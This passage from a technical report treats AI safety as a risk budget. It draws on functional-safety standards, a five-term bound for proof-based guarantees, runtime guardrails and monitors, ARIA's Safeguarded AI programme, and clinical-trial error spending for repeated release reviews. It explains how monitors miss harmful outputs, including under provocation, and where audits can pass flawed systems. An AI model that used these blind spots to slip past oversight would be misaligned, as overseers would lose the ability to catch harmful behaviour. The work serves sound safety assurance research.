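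ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, sorts AI technology into three classes without assigning it SILs. Class I covers technology that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III nobody knows of adequate ones. One system can contain several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. A separate scale describes how the system uses AI, from making automated decisions in a safety function to having no effect on safety. India adopted the report unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

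ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026. One issue is what to require of AI that reduces risk by less than a factor of ten, the minimum for SIL 1. Kindermann (2025), a manufacturer's head of functional safety, notes in a mailing-list post, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, that some people want only light rules for such AI. He suggests that its developers should still have to manage their requirements and offer solid proof that the concept works.

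IEC 61508 is also changing. Voting on the third edition of its general requirements closed on November 13, 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The new edition clarifies how AI fits within its scope but leaves much of the detail to outside guidance. It also separates the SIL a function requires from the "systematic capability" its developers have achieved, which addresses part of Redmill's complaint.

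For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends ISO 26262 to AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a study of software that estimates battery charge, explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model while ISO 26262 still covers the rest of the vehicle. But ISO/PAS 8800 does not solve the problem of dividing the risk. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that it assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for the AI component. Nobody has such a breakdown for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over.

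*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for with the limits for SIL 3 and SIL 4, and reports that railways do not currently use AI where they need those levels. Accuracy is not directly comparable with these limits, because many errors are harmless. But a model that made one decision per second with 99% accuracy would make 36 errors an hour. To meet even the loosest SIL 4 limit, no more than about 1 in 3.6 billion of those errors could be dangerous.

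The required reliability level can instead be assigned to a safeguard outside the model. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that checks an AI component against formal specifications while the component runs, and presents the monitor as the independent safety mechanism that ISO 26262 requires.

### The level for the example's monitor

In the example's fault tree, the monitor may miss 3 in 100 harmful commands, which is three-fifths of what the safeguards together may miss and requires only SIL 1. The required level depends heavily on how often the AI misbehaves. The table varies that rate while keeping the total budget and the monitor's three-fifths share fixed.

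| Harmful commands from the AI | Monitor's allowance | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 chance over five years | Misses 3 in 100 | SIL 1 |
| One per year | Misses about 1 in 8,300 | SIL 3 |
| One per week | Misses about 1 in 430,000, or 14 dangerous failures per billion hours | SIL 3 |

The company could test a claim of SIL 1 directly by giving the monitor a few hundred realistic harmful commands. SIL 3 would take far more tests, and the company could not rely on the development process instead, because a monitor built from a neural network would probably be in Class II or III. If the monitor and the AI came from the same base model, the company would also have to explain why they would not share blind spots.

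A cheaper design would rely less on the monitor. With one harmful command per year, the safeguards together can miss at most 1 in 5,000. If the company assumes only that the AI monitor stops nine out of ten, an independent limiter made of conventional software could miss up to 1 in 500 of the rest. That is SIL 2, and engineers already know how to build conventional software to that level. The limiter would work where fixed rules can identify a harmful command, such as an instruction to open a valve beyond its safe range. It would be much less useful against an AI that gives a user dangerous advice in ordinary language.

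## Splitting an AI safety guarantee among model, specification, checker and deployment

A conventional limiter stops only the commands that somebody has written a rule against. Developers of guaranteed-safe AI want broader coverage, so they would prove an upper limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on the probability that an AI system violates its safety specification according to its world model. The total risk also includes the chance that the world model, the specification or the proof is wrong, or that the conditions of use change.

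### The five-term bound

Suppose the company in the example uses its AI to balance an electricity grid, and the catastrophe is a long national blackout. Even with the proof, the blackout could happen in five ways.

| Term | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| m | The world model is wrong in a way that matters | The model treats two power lines as independent, but one storm can bring down both |
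| s | The specification omits the harm | It forbids overloaded lines but not rapid switching that ruins transformers |
| v | The verifier accepts a false proof | A bug in the checker lets an invalid step through |
| r | The risk that the proof allows comes about | The proof allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout, and the blackout happens |
| d | Deployment shift | Homeowners install far more solar panels than the model assumes |

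Call m, s, v and d the probabilities of the four flaws, and r the limit in the proof. Every catastrophe happens either with at least one flaw present or with none, so

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe and a flaw) + P(catastrophe and no flaw).

The first part is at most the probability that there is a flaw, which by the union bound is at most m + s + v + d. If there is no flaw, any catastrophe would violate the specification, the proof is valid, and the model matches the real grid. The second part is therefore at most r, which gives

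P(catastrophe) ≤ m + s + v + d + r.

The bound may be far too high, because many flaws never cause a catastrophe. If the specification has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a gap, and only 1 gap in 50 would lead to a blackout within five years, the company could enter 2 in 10,000 for s. It would need evidence for both the 1 in 100 and the 1 in 50.

Only r comes from a calculation. The other four terms are mostly degrees of belief about how well people have done their work, including the chance that the safety argument is flawed.

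### Why the checker's term can be tiny

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is easier than finding the factors of 8,051. An untrustworthy AI can do the search, because the checker rejects a bad proof wherever it came from. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People can review a program that short line by line, prove it correct, or run the same proof through several checkers that different teams wrote.

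This works only for formal proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and count only the top three levels as strong guarantees. A level 7 verifier searches for failures and would cover every possible input if it ran forever. A company using one would have to include in v the chance that the search was stopped too early.

A reliable checker doesn't reduce m or s, because it takes the model and the specification as given. It will accept a valid proof that the AI is safe even if the proof relies on a wrong model of the grid. Formally verified software has the same weakness. Attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that violated the proofs' assumptions.

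### Evidence for the larger terms

For m, engineers can compare the model's predictions with measurements and ask experts to audit its assumptions. This works best for physical systems, but even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues note, for example, that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person in the model a set of possible behaviors and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. A larger set is less likely to omit what people actually do, which lowers m, but it makes a small r harder to prove.

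Some critics think the world is too complex for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. That is a reasonable argument that a good model could exist, but a small m also requires the developers to know that their own model is good enough.

For s, experts can look for harms that the specification would permit, and AI systems can help by generating cases on which two draft specifications disagree. Writing a specification is manageable for a narrow device, such as a DNA synthesizer that must never make certain pathogens, although the list could still omit a pathogen. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on the user's circumstances, and people disagree about borderline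 cases. Developers can substitute something easier to measure, but an AI that optimizes for the substitute may find ways to satisfy it and still do harm.

For d, Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that conditions will change, partly because powerful AI creates new situations. Once drivers are used to self-driving cars, for example, they may drive more aggressively around them, and earlier test results would no longer apply. The developer can monitor whether incoming data still fit the world model and switch to a simpler backup controller when they don't. The term d covers changes that the monitor misses or the backup cannot handle. Simulating changes would provide some evidence about both kinds of failure, but only for the kinds of change that developers anticipate.

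### Bounding harm without knowing the right model

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate part of m. The system keeps many candidate theories of the world and adjusts the weight of each as observations come in. Before the AI acts, a guardrail calculates the probability of harm under every theory that is still plausible, and blocks the action if the highest of these exceeds a threshold. If the correct theory is among them, the highest probability is at least as high as the one it gives, even though nobody knows which theory is correct.

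To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (the true theory's starting weight),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list at every step, and the highest estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

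The company could count δ as part of its share for m. Because the result covers all steps at once, δ doesn't accumulate over the five years, as a chance of model error at each step would. But the threshold applies to every action, so with a million actions a day and an r of 2 in 10,000, the threshold has to be about 1 in 9 trillion.

A small δ also makes the guardrail very cautious. If δ is 1 in 10,000 and the true theory started with a weight of 1 in a million, α has to be below 1 in 10 billion. The guardrail then has to consider theories with almost no support, some of which will predict harm from ordinary actions. The company must also add to m the chance that none of the candidate theories is true, or that the true one started with less weight than the company assumed.

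Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game. In each episode, an AI chose up to 25 times among ten options with uncertain rewards. A reward above a set limit counted as an explosion and ended the episode. The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward, but it rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 1, it also usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true 50% chance of harm.

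The game had 1,024 candidate theories with equal starting weights, so a δ of 1 in 10,000 would require α to be below about 1 in 10 million. Such an α is at the end of the range where the AI could do almost nothing. A realistic setting would have far more theories, and a neural network would have to estimate their weights. Bengio and colleagues list correcting for that network's errors as an open problem.

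### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas. The programme's original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI control a system such as a power grid only with a proven limit on the probability of harm.

ARIA has since narrowed the programme. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why ARIA stopped choosing a team to develop specialized machine learning. General AI models were improving faster than expected, and many of the necessary abilities seemed likely to arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity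 projects that share £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. The programme ends in late 2027.

In software, m and s are easier to reduce. A model of a program mainly has to describe the code, the hardware and the attacker, and a requirement such as "no login without valid credentials" can be exact. ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions" on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, and a separate team will attack each finished system. Those attacks will test the assumptions, which the proof checker cannot do. There is some reason for optimism, because verified software from an earlier American programme withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. Success in software would provide much less evidence about an AI that gives general advice.

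In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's 2026 plan, Ammann expects that as proof-checking grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Ammann does not give these numerical shares of the risk, and treats the acceptable level of risk as a matter for the people affected. Dalrymple wrote the acceptable probability only as "p%". Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component but do not give any level of the ranking a share of a total. Bengio and colleagues calculate one limit on harm but do not divide it among components. The company would therefore have to choose its own shares.

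### Two published budgets

Two papers from 2026 do divide an AI risk budget, though along different lines. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, take automatic emergency braking in cars as their example. They adopt the aviation limit of one in a billion per hour and divide it among three causes of failure in the vision system: glare, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise from an aging sensor. Each cause counts in proportion to how often the car meets it:

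ω₁δ₁ + ω₂δ₂ + ω₃δ₃ ≤ 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Here δ is the failure rate allowed while a condition is present, and ω is the exposure weight, which can be read as the fraction of driving time with that condition. Noise is always present, so its weight is 1. Levy and Perl give no numbers for the other weights or for the shares, so the table uses invented weights and gives each cause a third of the total.

| Condition | Fraction of driving time | Contribution to the total, per billion hours | Limit while present, per billion hours |
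|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 10% | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| Scratches | 1% | 0.33 | 33 |
| Noise | 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Exposure weights allow looser limits for rare conditions, which saves effort, but any mistake in a weight directly changes the total. If lenses are scratched 5% of the time instead of 1%, the total rises to 2.3 in a billion. The average also hides the specific risk that worried the FAA, because somebody who drives with a scratched lens faces 33 times the overall limit on every trip.

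The split covers only failures to recognize pedestrians. It gives no share to the brakes, deliberate attacks or conditions outside the tested range, and the certificate stops applying if real conditions move outside that range. The formula covers each condition separately, although glare on a scratched lens may be worse than glare or a scratch alone. In the five-term bound, the budget divides only r and gives the other terms no share.

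Levy and Perl would check the limit by adding random disturbances to images and estimating how often the network misclassifies them. They present the braking system as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it. Their method gives a rate per disturbed image, and they do not explain how to convert it into a rate per hour. They set the number of images with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for sampling error. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the formula requires about 2.3 billion billion images.

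CENTRY, the system that Banerjee and Raju propose, tracks its risk shares for datasets, hardware and models after release. It observes what the AI receives and does, but not its internal workings. When the AI behaves unexpectedly, CENTRY estimates which component most likely caused the behavior and how much risk each component now carries. If a component's risk exceeds its share, CENTRY can restrict the data, computing power or model that the AI uses.

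Nobody can observe a component's risk directly. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behavior alone may not show which component is responsible, and they assign the effects of interactions between components by convention. They propose training CENTRY on incidents and experiments where investigators have evidence of the cause, but there may be few of these at first.

The three-way split leaves out the deployment context, human oversight, external tools and interactions among several AI systems. Developers could add all of these, according to the paper. CENTRY aims to keep every component within its share with probability at least 1 − δ, so a company would also have to allow for a chance of up to δ that at least one component exceeds its share.

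Because CENTRY limits expected harm, it treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people the same as the certain death of one person. A company could therefore stay within the budget by preventing small accidents while its chance of catastrophe rose.

### The least-cost split

If the company knows what it costs to reduce each of the five terms, it can work out the cheapest way to divide the budget. Suppose that every tenfold reduction in a term costs the same amount, k, which differs from term to term. Reducing a term to a share p then costs

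k × log₁₀(1/p).

Cutting the share by a further small amount x costs about k × x ÷ (2.3 × p). If k ÷ p is higher for the world model than for the checker, the company can save money by loosening the model's share by x and tightening the checker's by the same amount. The total probability stays the same. The company can keep saving in this way until k ÷ p is equal for all the terms, so in the cheapest split each share is proportional to its k:

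share = total budget × k ÷ (sum of all the k's).

The table applies this rule to the example budget of 10 in 10,000, with invented costs.

| Term | Cost of each tenfold reduction | Cheapest share |
|---|---|---|
| World model | $40 million | 4 in 10,000 |
| Specification | $30 million | 3 in 10,000 |
| Verifier | $1 million | 0.1 in 10,000 |
| Risk allowed by the proof | $9 million | 0.9 in 10,000 |
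| Deployment shift | $20 million | 2 in 10,000 |

The verifier gets the smallest share because it is the cheapest to improve. Cutting its share from 2 in 10,000 to 0.1 in 10,000 costs $1.3 million and frees 1.9 in 10,000 for terms that are more expensive to reduce.

The whole split costs about $357 million. Five equal shares of 2 in 10,000 would cost about $370 million, so with these figures the company would lose only about $13 million if it misjudged the costs and divided the budget equally.

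The company would have a bigger problem if no amount of money could bring a term down to its share. The formula assumes that money can always buy another tenfold reduction, which is doubtful for the specification because reviewers cannot count harms that nobody has thought of. If the company cannot get s below 5 in 10,000, it has to give the specification half the budget and divide the other half among the remaining terms in proportion to their costs. The world model's share then falls from 4 to about 2.9 in 10,000, and the share for deployment shift falls from 2 to about 1.4.

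Now suppose the company cannot get s below 1 in 100, which is ten times the whole budget. Even if the other four terms were zero, the bound would still be 1 in 100, so no split would work, however much the company spent on the proof or the checker. The true risk might be lower than the bound, but the company could not show that it was.

The developer could restrict the AI to a narrower task with a simpler specification, or decide not to deploy it. It could also add a safeguard that limits the damage when the specification has a gap. To reduce the risk of catastrophe from such gaps from 1 in 100 to the planned 3 in 10,000, the safeguard would have to prevent at least 97% of the catastrophes they would otherwise cause. The safeguard could not rely on the same specification, because it would then miss the same harms.

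## Spending an error allowance over repeated release decisions

Dividing a budget among the parts of a safety argument assumes that somebody judges the argument once. In practice, a company would collect evidence for years and repeatedly decide whether it justifies a release, and each time the company could wrongly decide that it does. Medical researchers have the same problem when they analyze a clinical trial's data before the trial ends. They divide a fixed allowance for error among the successive analyses.

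### Why repeated looks produce false positives

Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo, and the drug does nothing. Chance alone will make one group do somewhat better. Researchers often call a difference significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A single test at the end of the trial therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive, concluding that a useless drug has an effect.

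If researchers test a trial's data at the 5% level five times, at equal intervals, and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. Across five separate trials, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The figure for one trial is lower because each test includes all the earlier patients, so the five results tend to agree. Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that ten tests raise the chance to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Using a threshold of 1.07% for each of the ten tests brings the total back to 5%.

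In 1977 Pocock proposed using the same strict threshold at every look. For five looks it is about 1.6%, according to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*. In 1979 O'Brien and Fleming proposed thresholds that start very strict and relax to about 4% at the last look. Both methods required researchers to fix the number of looks before the trial began.

### The spending function

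Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, removed that requirement. Before seeing any data, the researchers choose a function α(t), which states how much of the total allowance α they may use by the time they have collected a fraction t of the planned information. It rises from 0 at t = 0 to α at t = 1. At each look, they subtract what they have already used from α(t). They then set the threshold so that, if the drug does nothing, the chance of crossing it for the first time at that look equals the difference.

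One choice gives thresholds close to those of O'Brien and Fleming:

α₁(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z ÷ √t).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is below x. Such a variable exceeds the constant z with probability α ÷ 2, so z is 1.96 when α is 5%. When t is small, z ÷ √t is far out in the tail of the curve, so the researchers may use almost none of the error allowance.

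Another choice resembles Pocock's method:

α₂(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t).

The table shows both for five equally spaced looks in a trial that tests only whether the drug is better than the placebo, with α at 5%. Lan and DeMets calculated the thresholds, which are in standard errors, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance.

| Look | Information so far | O'Brien-Fleming type: allowance used | Threshold | Pocock type: allowance used | Threshold |
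|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.001% | 4.23 | 1.5% | 2.18 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.19% | 2.89 | 2.6% | 2.14 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.1% | 2.30 | 3.5% | 2.11 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.8% | 1.96 | 4.3% | 2.09 |
| 5 | 100% | 5% | 1.74 | 5% | 2.07 |

A single test at the end would have a threshold of 1.64. The O'Brien-Fleming type has a final threshold close to that, so testing early makes the final test only slightly stricter. The Pocock type makes it easier to stop early, but its final threshold is higher, so a drug with a modest effect is more likely to miss it. Lan and DeMets suggest the O'Brien-Fleming type for trials in which long-term effects matter most.

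### Information time

The fraction t measures information, which may not grow in proportion to time. In a trial comparing averages, t is the number of patients observed so far divided by the target number. In a survival trial, it is roughly the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end. A trial that recruits slowly might have only 30% of its information halfway through its schedule.

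*Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes the trial that prompted the method. It tested propranolol, a heart drug, on 3,837 heart attack survivors. The monitoring board planned seven meetings and used O'Brien-Fleming thresholds. At the sixth meeting the result was 2.82 standard errors, above the threshold of 2.23, and the board stopped the trial almost a year early. Critics later pointed out that the thresholds assumed equal numbers of deaths between meetings, but the board had scheduled its meetings around its members' calendars. It was also unclear what the board should have done if it had wanted an extra meeting.

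A spending function limits how much of the error allowance researchers can use by each value of t. Under the Pocock type, they can use up to 52% by t = 0.4 and 71% by t = 0.6. If they add a look at 0.5, where the limit is 62%, that look gets about 10% of the allowance and the look at 0.6 gets about 9%, without changing the total.

Researchers must choose the function before seeing results, but they could still abuse the freedom to choose when to look. DeMets and Lan cite work showing that someone who tries hard enough can double the false-positive rate by timing the looks to suit the data. With the most common functions, however, even deliberate timing adds no more error than could reasonably arise by accident. An AI company has strong commercial reasons to pass a review, so a regulator might still prefer to set the dates in advance.

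### A chance of error and a chance of harm

In a drug trial, α is the probability of concluding that a useless drug works, not the probability that patients come to harm. Similarly, a company uses up its error allowance by reviewing data and its catastrophe budget by running the system. Doubling the number of reviews would give the company more chances to make a wrong decision, but it would not make the AI more dangerous on any given day. If the company skipped a year of reviews, it would use none of its error allowance that year, but any system in operation would still carry its usual risk.

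The method carries over to the chance of ever approving an unsafe system. The company first has to define "unsafe", for example as having more than a 5 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe over five years. It then starts from the hypothesis that its system is unsafe, and releases it only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that hypothesis. A false positive here means releasing an unsafe system.

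If the company started from the hypothesis that the system is safe, α would limit false alarms instead. A very small α would then make it harder to conclude that the system was dangerous.

Suppose the error allowance is 1 in 1,000 and the system can cause a catastrophe only after release. If the system is unsafe, the company has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing it, so the chance of catastrophe is also at most 1 in 1,000, even if the system would be certain to cause one once released. If the system is safe, the chance of catastrophe is at most 5 in 10,000 by definition. In both cases, the total stays within the example budget.

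Across a series of different systems, the company might approve several safe ones and one unsafe one, so it has to add the chance that any unsafe system passes to the remaining risk from all the safe ones. The company decides separately how much of that remaining risk to run in each year.

### Five yearly reviews of one system

Suppose the company first keeps its AI in a test environment, and a board decides once a year whether to release it. The allowance for wrongly approving release is a 1 in 1,000 chance across all five reviews, and each year adds a fifth of the planned evidence.

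| Review | Pocock type, per 10,000 | O'Brien-Fleming type, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.95 | Almost nothing (about 1 in 5 trillion) |
| 2 | 2.28 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 7.7 |

The Pocock type gives the first review about 30% of the allowance. The O'Brien-Fleming type gives it so little that the company could hardly release the system in the first year, however good the results looked.

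Testing directly for a catastrophe probability of 5 in 10,000 would take the company an enormous number of trials. But it could test one requirement from the earlier fault tree, that the monitor misses fewer than 3 in 100 harmful commands. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that the usual trial thresholds assume normally distributed results with known correlations. The normal approximation would be poor with so few misses, so the company should calculate exact probabilities and compare them with each year's part of the allowance.

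If the company tries 300 harmful commands a year and the monitor catches them all, it has good evidence after the first year. A monitor that misses 3 in 100 would catch 300 in a row with a probability of

0.97³⁰⁰ ≈ 1.1 in 10,000.

This is below 2.95 in 10,000, so the monitor passes its first review under the Pocock type. Under the O'Brien-Fleming type, it doesn't pass until the second review, when it has caught 600 in a row. A monitor that missed 3 in 100 would have a probability of about 1 in 86 million of doing that, which is below the limit of about 1 in 5 million. A single miss among the first 300 would raise the first year's figure to 11 in 10,000, so the monitor would fail that review under both types.

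The O'Brien-Fleming type seems the better choice for a catastrophic risk. DeMets and Lan warn that the early patients in a trial are not always representative of later ones, and the same is probably true of an AI system's early tests. The drawback is delay, which matters if the system is safe and useful.

### When each review concerns a new model

AI companies seldom keep one model for five years. If they release a new one each year, every review tests a new hypothesis, and last year's evidence may be of little use in judging this year's model. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) distinguishes this problem from repeated tests of a single hypothesis. In online testing, new hypotheses keep arriving, and the tester must decide on each without knowing how many more will follow.

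The simplest solution is to give each model its own part of the allowance, with the parts adding up to no more than the total. If the company doesn't know how many models there will be, it can give the first model half of the 1 in 1,000, the second a quarter and so on. By the union bound, the chance of approving any unsafe model is then at most 1 in 1,000, even if the tests are not independent. But the tenth model would get only about 1 in a million. Robertson and colleagues object that the chance of passing eventually falls toward zero.

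That objection is weaker when tests are easy to run. With an error allowance of 1 in 1,000, a monitor has to catch 227 commands in a row to show that its miss rate is below 3 in 100. If the company divides the allowance equally among five models, each monitor has to catch 280, only 23% more. Even with 1,000 models, each monitor has to catch only 454. Dividing a limit on harm requires far more tests. To show a miss rate below 0.6 in 100 with the same 1 in 1,000 allowance, a monitor would have to catch 1,148 commands in a row, about five times as many as for 3 in 100.

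Without a shared allowance, errors build up. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) observe that the US Food and Drug Administration in effect resets the error allowance for every new clinical trial. They simulated what could happen if a regulator did this for updates to a diagnostic algorithm. In one simulation, a developer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 percentage points worse on one measure of accuracy and 1.25 points better on another, alternating which measure got worse.

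One policy compared each proposal only with the latest approved version, using a 5% test. Over 200 rounds it approved about nine updates, and the share of sick patients whom the algorithm identified fell from 79% to about 72%. Feng and colleagues call this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. A stricter policy compared each proposal with every version approved so far and limited the total error. It approved about one update, and the share fell by only one percentage point.

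The stricter policy still set no lifetime limit. It allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds, and restored that allowance as old tests left the window. Feng and colleagues found that an unlimited window would make approvals too rare, and suggested thorough reviews by human experts every couple of years.

Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in *Alpha-Investing* (2008), is another way to keep approvals possible. The tester starts with some "alpha-wealth" and uses part of it on each test. Rejecting a hypothesis restores some of it, so a tester who keeps making discoveries can continue indefinitely.

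The method can restore wealth because it limits the expected number of false rejections relative to the expected number of all rejections. It does not limit the chance of making even one false rejection. If a company approved 2,000 updates under a limit of 1 in 1,000, it could expect up to about two to be unsafe. That might be acceptable for changes to a web page, but if an unsafe release causes a catastrophe, the 1,998 good ones do not make up for it.

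Some more recent online methods offer the stronger guarantee. *Online error control for platform trials* (2022) describes one, ADDIS-spending, which limits the chance of any false rejection and adjusts its thresholds to the results so far. However, its proof requires independent tests, and tests of two AI models are unlikely to be independent if the models share training data and are evaluated on the same benchmark.

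*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that online methods for approving updates control the error rate only if the data distribution stays the same. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues in which the better model kept changing, the stricter policy averaged about 69% accuracy on each measure, compared with 71% for never updating.

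### E-values and checking at any time

A spending function needs a planned total of information, but a company that monitors a system in use may have no planned end. E-values let the company check as often as it likes and stop at any time. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of someone betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are therefore evidence against it.

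Formally, an e-value is a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running version, like the bettor's wealth after each round, and its expected value is at most 1 whenever the bettor decides to stop. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever gets high:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and plans to stop on reaching $1,000. If the game doesn't favor the bettor, the chance of getting there is at most 1 in 1,000, because a higher chance would make the bettor's average final amount more than $1.

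The company could use this to test its monitor against the hypothesis that it misses at least 3 in 100 harmful commands. It starts with $1 and bets as though the true miss rate were 1 in 100. Every catch multiplies its money by 0.99 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.02, and every miss multiplies it by 0.01 ÷ 0.03, or one third. If the true miss rate is 3 in 100, the expected multiplier is

0.97 × (0.99 ÷ 0.97) + 0.03 × (0.01 ÷ 0.03) = 1,

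so the game is fair. If the miss rate is higher, the company loses on average.

With no misses, the company reaches $1,000 after 339 commands and can reject the hypothesis with a chance of error of at most 1 in 1,000. Each miss adds about 54 to the number of catches it needs. A single test with a fixed number of commands needs only 227 catches in a row, so being able to check after every command requires about 50% more commands. The company could also reach $1,000 in 227 commands by betting that the monitor never misses, but a single miss would then permanently reduce its money to zero.

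*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that some standard tools for changing a trial partway through are formally equivalent to tests with sequential e-values.

E-values also make it easy to combine evidence that may not be independent. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that the average of several e-values is a valid e-value no matter how they depend on one another. If three teams test the same hypothesis and get e-values of 3,000, 20 and 10, the average is 1,010, which is enough to reject the hypothesis at the 1 in 1,000 level. Their product, 600,000, is a valid e-value only under stronger conditions, such as independence.

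### Sequential tests for AI systems

Much of the recent work on AI uses these tests to raise alarms, so it limits false alarms. *E-valuator* (2025) turns the scores that a checking model gives to an AI agent's steps into a sequential e-value test. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of E-valuator with a simpler monitor that raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold using examples known to be safe or unsafe.

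On math problems, the simple monitor flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than either version of E-valuator. The anytime version of E-valuator also exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on solutions from Mistral-7B, a small language model. Ville's inequality is a theorem, so the likely cause is error in the betting odds, which E-valuator has to estimate from data.

For a catastrophe budget, missed dangers matter more than false alarms. In the same study, the monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs on one dataset, where the checking model had learned from similar examples. With a general-purpose checking model, they caught less than 80% of harmful outputs in conversations where people had tried to provoke them. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that a monitor is only as good as the scores it receives. They also show how to set the threshold to limit missed dangers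 instead of false alarms.

Banerjee and Raju describe a monitor by Zhang and colleagues that combines a few human-checked labels with many synthetic ones. The monitor calculates a lower limit on the system's current risk that remains valid at all times. If this limit exceeds the acceptable risk, the company has good reason to raise an alarm. For a release decision, the company would need an upper limit, because the risk can be large even when the lower limit is small.

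Some work starts from the hypothesis that a system is unsafe. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) considers how to choose a model's settings after training. For each setting, it tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds a limit, using an e-process to accumulate evidence against it.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies e-processes to audits in which the auditor chooses each test case after seeing earlier results. The paper defines a failure mode as a group of at least 5% of inputs on which the AI's average score falls below a target. The AI fails if the audit rejects the hypothesis that no failure mode exists, and passes if the audit rejects the hypothesis that this auditor's strategy will find one.

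In simulations with science questions, an auditor who already knew where an AI was weak needed only 15 to 25 observations to fail it at a 5% error rate. An audit can also find weaknesses that an average hides. Zhou and colleagues tested an AI system that extracts information such as housing problems from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the 83% target, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. An auditor that learned from each result concentrated on the weak categories.

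Passing an AI takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that if an auditor has a planned number of observations in which to find a failure mode, no valid test can do better than chance at passing the AI before all of them have been made, because the auditor might still find a weakness with the next case, however well the AI has done so far. A company therefore could not use a run of good results to cut such an audit short.

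A pass also depends on how good the auditor is. In the simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often missed the failure mode and passed a flawed system. The pass was statistically correct because the hypothesis concerned only what that auditor would find. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows the whole system is sound only as the number of observations grows without limit, and only if the auditor would eventually find any failure mode that exists. Even then, the result would not cover weaknesses that affect less than 5% of inputs, and a catastrophic failure could easily be much rarer.

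## Deciding when to run the risk over a system's life

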